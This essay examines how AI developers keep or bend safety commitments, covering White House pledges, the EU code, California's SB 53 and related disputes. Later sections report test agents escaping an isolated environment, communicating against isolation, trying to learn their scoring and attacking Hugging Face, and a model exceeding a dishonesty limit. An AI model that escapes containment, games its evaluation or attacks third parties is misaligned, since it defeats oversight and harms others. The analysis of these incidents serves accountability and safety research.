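For now, the delay counts slightly against the strong claim that safety always gives way, and it doesn't test the weaker claim that companies make only the sacrifices they can afford. It also doesn't clearly refute Karnofsky, who said only that no company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Better evidence would come from what Anthropic does if the security work isn't finished in January and a competitor has just released a stronger model. If the incentive explanation is right, Anthropic would start training anyway.

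## AI developers under the same safety rules

Anthropic's decisions about pausing are hard to interpret on their own, because nobody knows what another developer would have done in its place. When several developers are subject to the same rules or have made the same promises, researchers can compare their behaviour, as they have done with hospitals, though the same rule may burden one developer more than another.

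### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made the same eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. For example, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to guard against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House set no penalties and created no way of checking whether companies kept their promises.

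*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the team then discussed any disagreements.

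The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). The other ten scored 53% or less, and Apple came last with 13%.

The order of the leaders means little, because OpenAI satisfied only one more indicator than Anthropic and the two researchers had initially disagreed about roughly seven indicators per company. The gap between the top six companies, which averaged 74%, and the rest, which averaged 41%, is more informative. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and membership accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores.

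Much of this gap probably reflects what the companies sell. Eleven of them got no points for protecting model weights, but some of these largely don't develop models. Meta got none either, but it let people download its main models, so it had less reason to guard them. Half the companies could easily satisfy the commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images because they had no models that produced either. Apple signed last and had only five months to publish anything.

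Market incentives also explain some of the scores on individual indicators. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, and none did enough to help the public understand the technology. But eight got no points for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, although a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

The indicator most relevant to a company's internal workings was whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned this point, partly because they had made safety assessments a step in launching a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top scorers, missed it.

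The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a careful but secretive company would score poorly. They also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues couldn't know what the companies would have done without them.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act imposes legal duties on every company that supplies such models in Europe, and a company can show that it meets them by following the code. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

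*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and more than a dozen smaller companies as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list.

Companies had good reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Those that refuse don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They have to show in some other way that they comply with the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15m,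 and to restrict access to its models, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Meta did not sign the code, although the potential fines gave it a reason to. Its revenue was about $165bn in 2024, so a 3% fine would be about $5bn. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have even higher revenues, and all three signed. According to TechInformed, Meta said that the code was too restrictive and would take Europe "down the wrong path", and xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach". No Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

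Meta's business may explain its refusal to sign. A developer that lets people download its models can't monitor how they use them or withdraw them later, so some safety measures are harder for it to adopt. Mistral signed even though it also lets people download many of its models. But it is a French company that sells to European governments and businesses, which probably value its signature, whereas Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. Differences like these could explain the two decisions even if the companies had the same culture. Meta's leaders may also dislike European regulation more than Mistral's do, and knowing who signed isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

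Signing initially committed companies to very little. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. If a signatory has to delay a model to satisfy the office, its response will be much better evidence than its signature was.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

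California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that address catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage. Each developer writes its own framework, so the commitments that the law enforces differ between companies.

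Within weeks, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. On 5 February OpenAI had published a safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project said that this classification required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

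OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defends the company by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It concedes that the wording could be read as requiring the safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity capability that OpenAI used internally. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it also had no robust way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used the model, but it reviewed the activity only afterwards and admitted that this wouldn't be enough if the safeguards were required.

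Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports both sides' arguments. OpenAI said it was confident it had obeyed the law, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed with its judgement of the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on tests of independent work. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

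OpenAI's interpretation allowed it to release the model on time, as an incentive explanation would predict. But a drafting mistake would have produced the same dispute. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal drafts and emails from when it wrote the framework. If staff said in them that the safeguards depended on both abilities, OpenAI's account is probably true.

OpenAI also said it couldn't be sure the model had high cybersecurity capability and had classified it that way as a precaution. A less cautious classification would have avoided the argument. Developers therefore have a reason to doubt their own warning signs, which is the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

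According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one change to the bill protects a developer's false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with a vague framework can more easily argue that its own interpretation was reasonable. Under another change, developers don't have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send the state confidential summaries instead, so the public can't check compliance in the area that the dispute was about.

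### Other developers' frameworks

xAI had made a much clearer promise, which made it easier to see when the company broke it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the Midas Project's findings on four developers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts for its users than when it only talks to them.

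xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The threshold may have made xAI train its models to be more honest, or to do better on that test. The result may also have been partly luck. If a test has 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is hard to distinguish from 51%.

In its framework, Google promises new safety tests when an update brings a significant improvement. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the published tests of that model still applied. It later added that it had done further tests. A week after the release, Google announced a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

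Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic presented the new framework as an account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the older policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The company's more detailed promises stayed voluntary, and two months later it dropped its promise to pause. According to TensorFeed, a news site, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes in May 2026.

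A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, so the separate documents aren't surprising. They are harder to explain if the only risk was a $1m fine, which Anthropic could easily have paid. Perhaps Anthropic thought that breaking the law would harm it much more than the fine would. Or perhaps its lawyers routinely try to limit its liability without estimating the cost of each risk. Separating the documents may also have benefited the public, because Anthropic might otherwise have shortened its voluntary policy to reduce its legal risk.

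### Business position or culture

The main differences between the developers are as follows:

| Developer | White House score | EU code | What critics object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed in full | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework seemed to require |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed in full | Wrote a thinner document for SB 53 |
| Google | 77% | Signed in full | Relied on an older model's tests |
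| Meta | 67% | Not signed | Nothing in Gallagher's article |
| xAI | Not scored, as it made no commitments | Safety chapter only | Exceeded its own limit on dishonesty |

The last column gives a different argument for each company, but every argument let the company release its models without new delays. Shared incentives explain this well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that enacted American laws on advanced AI are mostly modest and based on what the industry was already doing, so companies lose little by complying until a framework interferes with a release. However, the Midas Project looks for broken promises, and nobody has counted the releases that developers quietly delayed because of their frameworks.

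Shared incentives don't explain why xAI exceeded a clear limit while Anthropic wrote a separate legal document. xAI was a newer company trying to catch up, and it faced no fine for breaking its own framework because SB 53 hadn't yet taken effect. An open breach would have hurt Anthropic more than it hurt xAI, because Anthropic had a safety brand and mainly business customers, while xAI's owner was known for ignoring critics.

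An analyst could therefore have predicted much of the difference from each company's customers and market position. Culture may explain the rest, but five companies are too few to separate its effects from those of the market, especially since founders choose both their markets and their staff. A change of owner would provide better evidence, as it did for dialysis clinics, particularly if the company kept the same products and customers.

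### What a $1m fine leaves out

SB 53's penalties look small compared with developers' revenues. The $1m maximum applies to each violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025), but a developer with revenue of $50bn a year earns that in about ten and a half minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10m, according to the legislature's analysis. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of this cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

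The table compares these penalties for a developer with $50bn of revenue and a model that cost $500m in computing power:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m | 10.5 minutes |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10m | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50m | Nearly 9 hours |
| SB 1047, later violations | $150m | Just over a day |
| EU AI Act | $1.5bn | 11 days |

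Suppose the new model would increase the developer's revenue by 2%, or $1bn a year. Delaying it for a week to finish the safeguards would cost about $19m, which is $18m more than the fine. Under the European law, a 1.3% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make the delay worthwhile.

But the developer may face other costs:

- A court can order it to change how it works. If an order delayed the same model by six months, this would cost $500m, so a 4% chance of one would outweigh the $18m.
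- A state can ask for the profits from the illegal conduct as well as a fine.
- Other states, customers and victims can sue too. Each lawsuit may also force the company to hand over internal documents, which can lead to more lawsuits.
- Businesses may choose a supplier they trust more, and researchers may choose another employer.
- Legislators may respond to a scandal with a stricter law.

Most of these consequences depend on something going visibly wrong. OpenAI suffered little obvious harm from the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but California sued it in November after its AI had attacked another company. Such consequences give developers a strong reason to avoid public accidents but a much weaker one to keep a promise when breaking it will probably do no visible harm. This matters because safety frameworks mainly address disasters that haven't happened yet.

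### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident revived the February dispute, because some experts again doubted that OpenAI had properly introduced safeguards against its models misbehaving.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on "an internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, failed to follow its own policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing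 control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say its chatbot has done. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system to recognise when agents depart from their instructions.

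OpenAI's reply is close to an incentive explanation. If every developer gains from testing quickly and other people bear much of the damage from failed tests, all developers will spend too little on containment, whatever their cultures. To judge between this explanation and Bonta's, we would need to know how often other developers lose control of their agents. We would also need the number of tests to interpret the figure of 80. Eighty failures in 10,000 tests would be a rate of 0.8%, half that of a competitor with eight failures in 500.

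The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The two verbs imply different explanations. If nobody passed the signs on to managers, OpenAI needs better monitoring and reporting. If managers saw them and carried on, it may need heavier penalties or different managers.

The main outside investigation, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), wasn't designed to settle this. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying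 to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

METR's report explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains OpenAI's. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded its own inquiry into the incident and its plans for preventing another. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report notes any important removals. METR has since called for fuller investigations. These would examine which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies would work, and could take months, according to The Decoder.

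### How decent employees make an irresponsible company

Bonta's complaint treats culture as the cause, but that leaves open how the culture had its effect, as it does when people blame a leak on poor safety culture. The essay *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* proposes several mechanisms, none of which requires anyone to intend the result.

One internal mechanism is selective hiring. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and 1,000 qualified people have honest estimates spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those who think the risk is below 5% will take the job, the company can choose from 250 people whose average estimate is 2.5%. All of them sincerely believe the work is fairly safe, and nobody has pressured them.

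Another is the penalty for dissent. An engineer who refuses to work on the project may lose the job to someone who will. According to the essay, refusing still has some effect, because finding a replacement takes time and the new person will probably be less skilled, but it can seem pointless unless many others refuse too. OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, though their aim was to bring back their chief executive.

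The third is divided information. If recognising a danger requires combining three facts, and three teams each know only one of them, the company can take a risk that any fully informed employee would have objected to.

An apparent OpenAI employee who commented on the essay thought selective hiring was "very real". People who worry about AI causing human extinction often refuse to join, and those who do tend to become stressed and leave. The employee guessed that most of the staff didn't take this risk seriously. Another reader replied that a company which makes worried people feel unwelcome is selecting its staff, even if its recruiters never ask applicants about their opinions.

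The employee thought promotion mattered more than dismissal or deliberate secrecy between teams, because people whose work was obviously useful to the company got more resources. Only one person had arguably lost a job for acting on such worries, and the circumstances were complicated. Secrecy probably made little difference, although teams in any large company drift apart unless managers work to prevent it.

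This is one person's impression, and someone who has stayed at the company may underestimate the risks of dissent. But whether it is right affects which remedies are likely to work. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to remind staff who deal with serious incidents of their rights every year. This should help if employees are keeping quiet out of fear, but much less if the people who would have complained never applied for a job there.

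### Getting used to warnings

Information can also lose its effect after it reaches the right people. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch to AI developers. They think four processes lead organisations to accept growing risks:

1. Pressure to deliver means that people who want to stop have to prove that there is a danger.
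2. People treat each success as proof that their methods are safe.
3. The division of work keeps warnings away from those who could act on them.
4. Outside inspectors gradually become less independent of the organisations they inspect.

The evidence comes from the Challenger disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Staff at Three Mile Island had come to handle minor faults informally because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

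Barkett and colleagues believe that all four processes occur in AI companies, which are also much younger and less experienced than NASA or Boeing were. If they are right, staff could follow every step of a safety framework and still approve something disastrous, as Vaughan thinks NASA's managers did.

Barkett and colleagues argue mostly by analogy. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can't show how often these processes end in failure. They also cite researchers who left AI companies complaining that their employers put products first, but people who leave are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay.

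OpenAI's records could provide a better test. If the company has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, investigators could compare how it reacted to the first few cases and to later ones. If normalisation had occurred, inquiries into similar failures would become shorter and lead to fewer changes over time. A company that was simply calculating would respond to each failure according to its likely cost. California may be able to make this comparison if the lawsuit gets far enough that OpenAI has to hand over documents.

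Europe's code is meant to regulate some of these internal causes directly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories have to decide who oversees, who manages and who monitors serious risks, and who checks that the system works. They also have to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Regulators can check an organisation chart or a budget fairly easily, but to judge a culture they would have to watch what people do.

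### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

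OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within limits it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could learn things that outsiders cannot infer from a published framework, such as whether a safety team's objection changed a release date, or how long a report of an escaped agent took to reach someone who could stop the test. Whether they do will depend on what each agreement covers. METR's summer investigation dealt with the agents' behaviour, and an evaluator who sees only models and test results will learn little about managers.

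The evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the companies. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Barkett and colleagues would prefer something like the American agency that investigates air accidents, which doesn't need an airline's permission and publishes its findings in full.

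METR now has people inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to compare them. For example, it could look at what each company did after the first report that an agent had escaped from a test. It would have to satisfy both companies' confidentiality rules to publish the comparison.
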